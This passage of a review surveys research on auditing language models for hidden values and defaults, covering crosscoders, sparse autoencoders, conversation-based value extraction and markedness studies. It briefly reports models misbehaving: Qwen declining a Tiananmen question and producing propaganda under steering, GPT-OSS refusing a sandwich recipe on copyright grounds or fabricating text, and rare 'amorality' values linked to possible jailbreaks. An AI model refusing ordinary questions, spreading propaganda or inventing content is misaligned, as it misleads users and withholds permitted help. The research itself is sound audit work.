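where P(i, j) is the share of exchanges that contain both features. It equals 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are independent. Suppose that 1% of prompts mention ageing parents, 1% of answers recommend paid carers, and 0.8% of exchanges do both. The result is log 80 / log 125 = 0.91, which is very high although the topic is rare. An auditor could calculate this for each model and look for pairs that are strongly linked in only one of them.

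Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They found that the link between role-play prompts and answers that treat objects as people grew stronger over the generations. When they tested this with 185 new role-play prompts, GPT-5 personified objects in almost every answer, which few auditors would have expected.

For searches within a single dataset, the researchers added a filter that discards pairs of features with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because the connection is obvious. Applied to family advice, the filter would probably discard "ageing parents" with "nursing homes" and keep "ageing parents" with "career advice". This would hinder a search for unmarked defaults, because a default often looks too obvious to mention.

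The technique finds faint patterns. In one test, Jiang and colleagues planted a link between academic style and conservative economic opinions in a collection of 10,000 texts. A language model given the collection in ten batches detected the political slant in six batches when the planted texts made up 1% of the collection, but in only one when they made up 0.2%. The feature pairs revealed the link more reliably, though the researchers found the relevant pairs using keywords they chose because they knew what they had planted.

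### The features without labels

Goodfire's labels cover 61,521 of the 65,536 features, leaving 4,015 (about 6%) unlabeled. Goodfire said it had removed a significant portion of harmful features, which Jiang and colleagues suggest may explain the missing labels.

If that is the reason, the gap matters more to a search for values than to a search for style. The missing 6% of features would not be random, and might well include contempt for particular groups or approval of violence. An auditor would especially want to know what a model assumes about these subjects. A difference there could still show up through a related feature, such as one for heated political argument, but under a vaguer name. Finding no difference would therefore mean little until someone repeated the search with an autoencoder whose features are all available. Deciding which features are harmful also takes a value judgement,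 which an auditor inherits by using the tool.

### Word probabilities, and features that a language model lists

Jiang and colleagues compare texts that the models wrote, whereas *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict existing texts. For each word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents, Tjuatja and Neubig join a 768-number embedding of the word in its context to the two probabilities that the models gave it. They scale up the probabilities to account for 70% of the input's total magnitude, because two numbers among so many would otherwise have little influence. They then train an autoencoder with 3,000 features on these inputs.

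A feature stays on the list if the models' probabilities for its most typical words differ by more than 0.1 at the median, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each group of words and checks the name in a second pass. The researchers then correct inaccurate names by hand and discard incoherent groups.

Both models are evaluated on the same text, so they can't appear different merely because they wrote about different subjects. The method also finds differences that don't show up in an overall score. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B predicted the collection almost equally well, with per-word perplexities (lower means better prediction) of 9.86 and 9.80. Yet Tjuatja and Neubig found more distinguishing features when comparing the two model families than in any comparison within a family.

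The features Tjuatja and Neubig highlight are nearly all about form: tabs, quotation marks, archaic spellings, set phrases. Llama was better at predicting "morrow" in the old spelling "to-morrow", and when both 13B models wrote freely, Llama produced it 20 times in 5,000 texts and OLMo never did. Christian and colleagues showed with "Freedom" and "Love" that a value assumption can affect a single word, but their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. In ordinary prose, the assumption that children should house their parents is spread over many sentences and may barely affect the probability of any one word.

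A language model can also generate the features. It reads each conversation and lists ten or twenty notable properties, a program clusters the embeddings of these properties, and the model names each cluster. The resulting features are often broader and easier to understand than an autoencoder's, because the model can give a reason for applying a feature. But the model lists only the properties it picks out as notable, so this method has the same blind spots as the proposer. An autoencoder records thousands of features for the same conversation, including ones that no reader would think worth mentioning.

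### Crosscoders and why they favour what models share

Researchers compare the models' internal activity by running both on the same text and recording the activations in a middle layer. The recordings cannot be compared directly because each model represents information in its own way. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models. It combines the two recordings into one set of feature activations, from which it reconstructs each recording separately. Every feature *i* therefore has two decoder vectors, d_i^A and d_i^B, which are the directions it adds to the reconstructions for models A and B.

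If a feature matters only to model A, its vector for model B should be short. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_i^A = |d_i^A| / (|d_i^A| + |d_i^B|)

An R of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and an R of 1 means it belongs to A alone. If the feature's vector has length 3 in A and 1 in the other model, R is 0.75.

Earlier researchers used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) apply them to models from different developers. The two models' activations must first be matched, because "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers' program extends the shorter stretch of tokens until both stretches contain the same text, then uses the activations at the last token of each.

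Ordinary crosscoder training is biased against features found in only one model, which are the ones an auditor wants, because it minimises the total reconstruction error of both models with a limited number of features. Suppose a shared feature would reduce each model's error by 2, and a feature found only in model A would reduce A's error by 3. Training favours the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 4, even though the other feature matters more for reconstructing A. In a standard crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89, and none of the extreme features was completely exclusive to one model.

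### Reserving features for each model

The remedy that Jiralerspong and Bricken propose is the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides up the features before training. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 features, about 6,550, belong only to model A, another 5% belong only to model B, and the rest are shared. The training error is

L = |x^A − x̂^A|² + |x^B − x̂^B|²

plus a small term that revives inactive features. The program builds x̂^A only from A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂^B only from B's own and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A thus has nothing to gain from serving B, and shared features can't take its place.

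Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when there were fewer features than concepts, as is probably the case in real models. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly classed as exclusive, and others matched no concept. The researchers accept the extra false positives because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

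The design naturally leads to false positives because the reserved places exist whether or not the models differ in that many ways, and training tends to fill them anyway. The relative decoder norm (R) cannot be used to detect these errors, since every reserved feature has an R of exactly 1 for its own model.

A separate check tests whether a feature is exclusive to one model. A simple linear map, trained without the crosscoder, translates the feature's direction from one model into the other. The direction is then added to each model's activity (steering), and Claude 4.1 Opus rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the effects were least similar. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of the standard crosscoder, which suggests that the design is better at isolating features exclusive to one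 model.

A high score does not establish a difference in values. One feature with the maximum score was about floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen only repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen has surely encountered floating islands, so the translation may have failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that an exclusive feature shows a difference in how two models represent something, and that the other model may still know the concept. They also say that most of the exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour.

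### Party alignment and American exceptionalism

Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the dispute over China's "debt trap" diplomacy. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great and has a special mission. All of these features had the maximum exclusivity score. A standard crosscoder trained on the same two models found only a single, less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature.

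To see what the features do, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the models with

x′ = x + α s d

where *d* is the feature's decoder vector, *s* is its highest activation in the training data and α is the strength. They used 30 questions about China for one feature and 30 about the United States for the other, and Claude rated the answers.

The evidence for the party feature is fairly strong because steering it in either direction changed the model's answers. Without steering, Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature (positive α) produced propaganda, and weakening it (negative α) produced a more truthful answer. The same pattern appeared on other sensitive subjects. Since weakening the feature removed the refusal, the feature probably contributes to the refusal in ordinary use. A second comparison found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but that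 model is built on Qwen3 8B, so the result is not fully independent.

The Llama result is weaker. Strengthening the feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. This shows that Llama can produce such claims when steered, but not that the feature shapes its normal answers, as a value assumption would have to. The steering was also strong. In the paper, a strength of 1 equals the highest activation in the training data, and the tests of this feature went up to 10. An auditor looking for a pro-American assumption in Llama would still need to find it in unsteered answers, perhaps to questions that don't mention the United States.

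Repeated training gave the same ranking. The five runs varied the random starting point and the number of reserved features. The party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. If an auditor trains only one crosscoder and finds nothing, that result may be due to chance.

### Whether these features were unanticipated

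The paper's subtitle calls the discovery unsupervised, which is true of the training. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say they expected the ideological features, which they had hypothesised from earlier work by Rager and colleagues on topics that language models avoid. Most auditors asked to predict how a Chinese and an American model differ would probably have listed government censorship first. The features also have names, and nobody has tested whether scores on known axes would predict them.

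The second comparison produced the one discovery that the two researchers say they had not anticipated. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on those grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce. This feature does reflect a judgement that respecting the owner's rights comes before helping the user. Although the researchers had not thought of it, it might not have surprised a lawyer at OpenAI.

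The selection of features for study was much less open-ended than the training. Claude read the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly, wrote a short explanation and said whether the feature was related to anything potentially harmful. Its instructions listed examples, including prejudice, censorship, deception, violence and medical misinformation, and ended with a catch-all for any other concerning pattern. The researchers prioritized the features it marked "yes". Censorship was on the list, so the party feature was likely to be prioritized. A feature for "adult children take their parents in" would almost certainly have received a "no", even if it were exclusive to one model. The crosscoder could therefore have found an unanticipated assumption about family life that would have been set aside during screening.

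Nobody could use these features without labels, because each is only a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. But a label can be incomplete. Claude described one GPT-OSS feature as being about OpenAI in general, and only steering showed that it made the model claim to be ChatGPT. A label can also suggest a value where there may be none. In another of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, one confirmed hypothesis was that the model LLaVA-NeXT appeals to common knowledge in ways that imply consensus, which an auditor might take for conformity. But the printed example is a refusal followed by a stray remark beginning with "nobody", and Jiang and colleagues describe such words in their summary as nonsensical artefacts.

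The usual test of a label is too easy to catch such mistakes. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave Claude a label with ten strongly activating texts and ten random ones, and counted the label as good if Claude sorted at least 80% of the texts correctly. Suppose a feature responds to the view that children owe their parents care, but its label is only "care of elderly parents". The label would pass despite omitting the value, because hardly any random texts are about elderly parents. For an audit of values, the comparison texts should be on the same topic but leave the feature inactive. To pass, the label would then have to be specific enough for Claude to distinguish advice that treats care as the children's duty from advice that doesn't.

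## Values extracted from open conversation

Researchers can also have a language model read ordinary conversations and name the values it finds, instead of screening learned features. They then group the names, because thousands of separate labels are too many to study one by one. This bottom-up approach needs neither a second model for comparison nor a predefined list of values. The results depend heavily on what the model labels as a value and how the researchers form the groups.

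### Values in the Wild

The list of 3,307 values that Anthropic used to seed the stress test came from the largest study of this kind. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the answers in 91% of them. The analysis had five steps:

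1. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required, on four levels from "What's the capital of France?" to "Should I change careers?" The researchers kept the upper two levels, which left 308,210 conversations (44%).
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated in each conversation, using one to four words per value.
3. To protect privacy, the system dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations.
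4. A clustering program sorted embeddings of the remaining 3,307 labels into groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote descriptions of the groups and merged near-duplicates. Repeating this produced 266 groups, then 26, then 5.
5. The researchers reviewed every group and rewrote names and descriptions that they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

A value here is any normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, the label might be "personal agency" when the assistant suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" when it suggests using the job to learn new skills. The same procedure could distinguish the two answers about the 81-year-old father, because both "elderly welfare" and "filial piety" are on the list.

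| Top-level group | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Quality, efficiency, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, respect, community |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, authenticity, autonomy |

### What the human check covers

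Six annotators reviewed the extraction on 80 conversations and accepted the labels in 98.8% of cases, presumably 79 of the 80. Each annotator thought of values they would have named, then judged whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. This standard is fairly lenient, since a plausible label like "thoroughness" is easy to accept once seen. The researchers did not measure agreement between annotators, which they list as a limitation. The 80 conversations were ones that users had submitted as feedback, so they may differ from ordinary traffic.

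The check provides little evidence about rare labels. A value that occurs in 0.04% of conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 80. To learn whether Claude applies the label "filial piety" correctly, someone would have to check conversations that received it.

The conversations were with Claude, and Claude also labelled them. Huang and colleagues mention that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness. Like any judge model, it may also miss assumptions that it shares with the model it is judging.

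### A few service values and a long tail

The five values Claude expressed most often were "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%), "transparency" (17.4%), "clarity" (16.6%) and "thoroughness" (14.3%). Together they account for nearly 24% of all value mentions. The most common value among users, "authenticity", appeared in only 3.8% of conversations. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers inferred Claude's values from its conduct but counted users' values only when users stated them.

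Two examples in the paper, both from a public collection of chatbot conversations, show that some labels are more interesting than others. In one, a user wants a shorter title for an artificial pudding sold online. The labels are "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence", which mostly describe an assistant doing what the user asked. In the other, a user demands proof that Islamic law forbids currency trading. The assistant sets out both sides and recommends a qualified scholar, and the labels include "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". These are closer to value assumptions, because another adviser might have given a ruling.

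Three quarters of the values are rare, each occurring less than 0.04% of the time. If that is a share of conversations, each appears in fewer than about 120 of the 308,210. These rare values include "architectural clarity" and "national security", and most assumptions about family life would be among them. They also include undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which occurred about 0.01% of the time, or in roughly 30 conversations. The undesirable values led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions), which they reported to Anthropic's safety teams.

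To find out where a value occurs, Huang and colleagues compared its frequency in each type of task with the frequency they would expect if the value and the task were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √( E (1 − p_v)(1 − p_t) )

Here O is the observed number of cases, E is the expected number, and p_v and p_t are the overall shares of the value and the task. A result above 4.33 or below -4.33 is significant after correcting for 3,307 comparisons. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" was far more common than expected in relationship advice. VibeCheck would probably have dropped both, because its separability score averages over all topics.

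The formula could even help to show that the assistant's answers give the father no say. The extraction prompt covers only values that the assistant expresses, so an answer that ignores his wishes gets no label for that. But if answers often ignore such wishes, labels such as "patient autonomy" should be rarer than expected in conversations about old parents. Suppose that, out of 300,000 conversations, 3,000 are about old parents and 3,000 have a label for autonomy. By chance, 30 conversations would be in both groups. If only 5 are, r = −25 / 5.42 = −4.6, which is just significant.

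Most values in the tail are too rare for their absence from a task to be significant. When a value never occurs in a task, r is about −√E, where E is the expected count, so the absence is significant only if E is at least 19. For a value that appears in 120 conversations and a task that makes up 1% of the sample, E is about 1. The paper's charts for particular tasks also show only the values that are unusually common there.

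### Which of the values are new

Huang and colleagues report that every value in Schwartz's theory, and every one of the 36 that the psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973, seems to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. Schwartz's "stimulation", for example, corresponds to groups such as "playfulness and humor". This is an informal judgement, and the standard is easy to meet because almost any value will resemble something among 266 groups. The paper also doesn't count the labels that lack an equivalent on the human lists, which would be the candidates for unnamed values.

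Second, practical and epistemic values make up more than half of all mentions, while few of the human frameworks the researchers examined include anything like "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". The researchers suggest that AI systems may need value frameworks of their own. But Rokeach's list already includes "helpful", "logical" and "capable". The difference is how large a share of the total these values take up.

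Even the large share is not very surprising. Many people use Claude for cognitive work, and Anthropic trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. An auditor listing expected values beforehand would probably have put helpfulness first. Discoveries are more likely in the tail, where a value with a familiar name may appear in a setting where nobody had reported it. Huang and colleagues did not test whether scores on known axes predict any of the labels.

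### Decisions made before the grouping

The definition of a value is broad enough to include both thoroughness in a sales report and duty to a parent. Huang and colleagues considered excluding the ordinary helpfulness people expect of an assistant, but kept it because it makes up a substantial part of what the system expresses.

They also tried a narrower extraction prompt, which covered only values that the assistant stated outright and excluded routine politeness and professionalism. It returned no values for the pudding title. Across the sample, the prominent labels were now "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%). The conversations came from the same service and family of models, but the choice of prompt changed how a reader would describe the assistant's character.

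The subjectivity filter removed 56% of the conversations because value judgements seemed unlikely to appear in mostly factual exchanges. The prompt's examples of such exchanges include "What are the symptoms of diabetes?", and a question about what care homes cost would probably also qualify. Yet an answer in dollars depends on an assumption about the user's country, and an answer that covers only private homes depends on an assumption about who pays. These conversations would therefore be worth keeping in a search for unstated defaults.

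The extraction step also mixes the model's values with those of its users. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if someone asks for a prayer, the label "religious devotion" may describe the prayer rather than the assistant. When users expressed a value and Claude supported it, Claude expressed the same value about 20% of the time. "Filial piety" could therefore come largely from users who raised it. Two models can also appear to have different values because their users differ. "Academic rigor" was among the top values for Claude 3 Opus, but the most common task in that model's sample was writing academic papers.

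### Three groupings of the same list

Huang and colleagues decided in advance to have four levels with five groups at the top. The program's target was to shrink the list by the same ratio at each step, which alone would have given about 380 groups, then 44, then 5. The actual counts, 266 and 26, were lower, presumably because near-duplicates were merged. If they had specified eight top-level groups, the program would have produced roughly eight, and family might have had its own group.

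The measure of similarity matters at least as much as the number. The 2025 taxonomy groups values whose names and descriptions have similar embeddings. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, relates values by whether they tend to occur in the same conversations. The researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339. Claude then marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and a statistical procedure reduced the marks to four axes. Warmth and rigour sound like they belong in separate groups, but they became opposite ends of one axis because responses with more of one tend to have less of the other.

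This study covers newer models and controls for what users asked and which values they expressed. But the four axes capture only 15% of the variation, and according to The Decoder, that is 15% of what remains after those controls. Most of the 339 values contribute little to any axis, so a rare assumption about families would hardly register. The differences between models are also small, the largest being Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations. The method began as open-ended discovery, but this study took its 339 labels from the 2025 list, so a value that only the newer models express had no label of its own.

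The third grouping, ValueMap, appeared in October 2026. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, wanted to know what else changes when a developer trains a model on a single value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, on one value each. They then measured how far each copy's choices supported the other values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If *a* is the original model's score on another value and *a′* is the copy's score, the effect of the training is

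G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose the original model's score for honesty is 0.4. If training on kindness raises it to 0.7, G is 0.5, because the training has closed half the remaining gap. If the score falls to 0.2, G is −0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted G, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the values' effects on the model's internal activity was a better predictor, and the best methods using it reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. The researchers measured each value's effect as the difference between the model's average activity during responses that supported the value and during responses that opposed it.

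ValueMap groups values by these differences in activity. Liu and colleagues used it with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to sort the 266 value groups from *Values in the Wild* into four clusters. They did not train any model on these values, so the map shows only which ones resemble one another inside Olmo. For a different set of values, that resemblance moderately predicted the effects of training.

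| Grouping | What puts two values together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Similar wording | Practical, epistemic, social, protective, personal |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Occurring in the same conversations | Deference–caution, warmth–rigour, depth–brevity, candour–execution |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | Similar internal activity in Olmo | Attunement, rigour, stewardship, integrity |

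Attunement covers healthy relationships and emotional growth, which the 2025 taxonomy divides between social and personal values. Rigour combines careful reasoning with doing a task well, so it includes values from both the epistemic and practical groups. Stewardship covers the long-term welfare of society and third parties, and overlaps with the protective group. Integrity, which groups truth-seeking with professional codes of conduct rather than with careful reasoning, has no close counterpart in the taxonomy.

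Liu and colleagues also sorted 49 of the trained values by each taxonomy and checked whether training on values in the same group had similar effects. ValueMap scored 2.61 standard deviations above the average of random groupings. The 2025 taxonomy, which groups values by wording, scored 0.95, only a little better than chance. The test favours ValueMap because Liu and colleagues had chosen a measure of similarity that predicts these effects. The 2025 taxonomy may still be more useful for an overview of what Claude's answers emphasise.

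None of the three would help much with the father. Giving him a say could belong to attunement, because it concerns a family relationship, or to stewardship, because he is a third party to the conversation. Either way, a report on the four groups would not mention him. An auditor looking for unanticipated assumptions has to read the small groups or the labels, and can use the large groups only to decide where to start.

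### Asking models for their own value words

*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses ValueLex, a method that keeps users' values out of the results by having models name their own values with no users involved. ValueLex relies on the lexical hypothesis from personality psychology, which holds that the traits that matter most to a group end up as single words in its language.

The researchers gave more than 30 models prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". They also varied the sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is, and counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent. The 525 respondents produced 43,884 words, which came down to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis then found sets of terms that tended to occur together, clustering of word embeddings refined the sets, and GPT-4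 named them. The result has three dimensions with two parts each:

- Competence: the model's own ability ("accuracy", "knowledge") and its usefulness to people ("helpful", "informative")
- Character: social warmth ("friendliness") and ideals ("altruism", "patriotism")
- Integrity: professional conduct ("confidentiality") and ethics ("justice")

Biedma and colleagues conclude that language models have a structured but non-human value system, but their own comparison with Schwartz's ten basic human values casts doubt on the "non-human" part. They match seven of the ten to their three dimensions: achievement and power to Competence, benevolence and universalism to Character, and echoes of conformity, tradition and security to Integrity. The dimensions also look very much like ability, benevolence and integrity, which the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 as the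 qualities that make a person trustworthy at work. If the two sets are the same, treating them as different because they have different names would be an example of the jangle fallacy.

Models without fine-tuning produced 564 distinct words from a much smaller total, and these words fell into four dimensions close to Schwartz's. One LLaMA model listed family, happiness, money, health and faith, much as a person might, while fine-tuned models listed words like "confidentiality" and "objectivity". Fine-tuning seems to have produced this professional tone by teaching the models to describe themselves as good employees, which is informative, though the values they list are still human ones.

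Biedma and colleagues do identify one structural difference, which is that Competence and Character do not conflict, whereas achievement and benevolence do in Schwartz's circle. They suggest that this is because models lack personal motives. A simpler explanation is that a model listing its values never has to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios force such choices, and the priorities ten newer models showed in them differed from their questionnaire answers. A list of value words is probably no better a guide than a questionnaire to the advice a model gives about an ageing father. The 525 respondents are also less diverse than they sound, because many are the same model with different settings.

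### Generation from almost no prompt

Asking a model about its values makes values the topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) instead wrote 36 openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and had 16 open models continue them. They also left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss when the template was in place, but wrote stories, exam questions, computer code and sermons without it.

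Each model produced 16,000 texts, for a total of 256,000. Kwon and Zou cut off passages where a model got stuck repeating a phrase, and GPT-OSS-120B then labelled each text with a category and subcategory in its own words. The texts differed clearly between the four model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common category was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models produced religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. The main findings held when they changed the labelling model or the embedding model.

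In Together AI's summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), the researchers write that they expected the model families to produce similar mixtures of topics. They did not anticipate that more than half of GPT-OSS's output would be about programming and mathematics.

These findings are about topics, however, not values. If a language model keeps returning to religion, its mix of training data is a likelier explanation than a belief that religion is important. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from exam data. The topics also don't show what a model is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

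The labels also hide any values that the texts contain. One DeepSeek text urges readers to turn to the Bible and quotes several verses. It assumes something about how people should live, but its label, "religion", would also fit a neutral history of the Reformation. The summary overstates the case when it describes the output as a glimpse of what a model learned before alignment and prompting take effect. The sample includes models that developers had already fine-tuned, and removing a template does not undo that training.

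Kwon and Zou have released all the texts, so someone could run Huang and colleagues' extraction prompt on them. The model could not be repeating a user's values, because there would be no user. The problem of the prayer would be worse, though, because nearly every text imitates some kind of document, and the devotion in a sermon may come from the genre rather than from the model's values. The models also chose their own subjects, so most of GPT-OSS's texts would be about algorithms and number theory, and very few would be about questions such as who should look after an old man.

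## What models assume about people and places when the prompt does not say

Unlike Kwon and Zou, users normally name a subject, but they leave almost everything else open. Suppose someone asks for a very short story about a person who loses their job, and a model writes this:

*Emma lost her job on a Thursday. She told her roommate, cancelled her gym membership and spent Sunday morning in bed, updating her résumé. Six weeks later she had an offer from a company across town. The health insurance would start on her first day.*

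The story never mentions Emma's age, faith or country, but most readers would probably picture a woman of about thirty who doesn't go to church and lives in the United States. If she had been 63, a practising Muslim or a resident of Jakarta, the story would probably have mentioned it.

Linguists call this asymmetry markedness, meaning that people label the exception and leave the ordinary case unnamed. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) trace the idea to grammar, where English marks a plural noun with an -s and adds nothing to the singular. Later scholars extended it to social categories. Waugh observed in 1982 that American texts often mention race when describing people who are not White, but rarely when describing White people. The unmarked category can change with the setting. For example, people say "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse".

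Methods that analyze text can easily miss an unmarked default, because the evidence is what the text omits. A proposer finds no difference between two models that both write about people like Emma. The extraction prompt that Huang and colleagues used labels only what a text expresses, and a sparse autoencoder's feature for Islam would be inactive, as it is for most texts. Researchers can find such omissions only by comparison, and they have tried four kinds: comparing texts about named groups, adding an identity to a prompt to see what changes, counting what a model fills in over many outputs, and asking questions whose answers differ between countries.

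### Comparing texts about named groups

Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe an imagined person from each of 15 groups, which combined five ethnic categories with three genders. A typical prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model answered six prompts per group, 15 times each, for a total of 2,700 descriptions.

A program then looked for words that distinguished each group from an unmarked one. It took the log of the ratio between a word's odds in the two sets of texts, divided that by its standard error, and kept the word if the result was above 1.96. Words for "Asian woman" had to pass this test twice, once against descriptions of White people and once against descriptions of men. In one example, GPT-4 described an Asian woman with almond-shaped eyes, a petite frame and irises that held the secrets of her ancestry. It described a White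 man with pale skin that reddened if he forgot his sunscreen.

This method has an advantage over older tests because it finds the distinguishing words in the texts without a predefined list. When the researchers counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people, those words were more common in GPT-3.5's texts about White characters than in its texts about Black ones. The list missed phrases about strength and resilience that sound like praise.

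This method, however, requires researchers to choose the default in advance. Cheng and colleagues chose "White" and "man" as the unmarked categories because earlier research had found that web text treats them that way. Their results show how a model portrays other groups but cannot show which group it treats as the default. The comparison texts were not fully unmarked either, because the prompt specified the man's race.

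### Finding the identity that changes the answer least

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, began with a prompt that names no identity. GPT-4o wrote 100 scenes between two people, Alex and Blake, such as an employee asking a cautious supervisor to approve a presentation. GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then played Blake. They did so once without demographic information and again with labels such as "Hispanic" or "old person" for both characters. Tan and Lee embedded the replies and calculated the distance

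C = 1 − cos(e_label, e_none)

between each labelled reply and the unlabelled one. If a model already takes Blake to be able-bodied, the label "abled person" should add nothing, and C should be small. The label with the smallest average distance is therefore the candidate default.

With only five models and short lists of labels, several models could easily have the same closest label by chance. The last column below gives the chance that at least one label on a list would be closest in that many models if each model's closest label were random.

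| Closest label for Blake | Models, out of five | Labels on the list | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | 5 | 3 | 1% |
| Atheist | 4 | 5 | 3% |
| Middle-aged | 4 | 3 | 14% |
| Native-born | 4 | 3 | 14% |
| White | 3 | 5 | 29% |
| Average-looking | 3 | 3 | 63% |
| Centrist | 3 | 3 | 63% |
| Male and female | 2 each | 4 | 100% |

The paper's abstract describes the default persona as a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, White, atheist, centrist man. Only the first two rows are hard to attribute to chance. "Man" has no support as a default for Blake, although "male" did better as a label for Alex.

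Even if adding a certain label reliably produces the reply closest to the unlabelled version, the model may not have assumed that label. The label may just have no effect on the reply. A supervisor's remarks about a presentation would be the same whether the model had assumed an able-bodied person or had assumed nothing about the person's body. Other labels bring in stock phrases. When Gemma 2 played an old person talking to a young one, it added "honey", "kid" and "my dear", which made the reply very different from the unlabelled version. Middle age may come closest because it has fewer stock phrases. In Emma's case, adding "31-year-old" to the prompt might change very little and adding "Muslim" might bring in a mosque, but that would also happen with a model that had no default age or faith.

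The same problem affects a study of culture. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture, and they ran each version 20 times, which produced 600 metaphors. They tested whether the metaphors from prompts that named no culture were closer on average to the American ones than to those for each of the other countries.

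The culture-free metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in six of the 20 comparisons and to another country's in two. The other 12 showed no significant difference.

| Concept | Closer to the United States than to | Closer than the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |
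| Freedom | India | Brazil |

With so many comparisons, one or two would probably pass by luck, and all three results for success and freedom only just passed. The results for time and death are stronger, but the metaphors suggest another explanation. For death in India, 17 of the 20 outputs used the same image, a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky. Most outputs for China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Almost any other metaphor would be far from these, whatever culture it came from. Chang and colleagues also note that the culture-free metaphors were often poetic but not explicitly tied to any culture's symbols. Adding "United States" to the prompt may change little, while adding "India" produces a stock image. That would also be markedness, but it is a weaker claim than that the model defaults to an American view of death.

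### Counting what the model fills in

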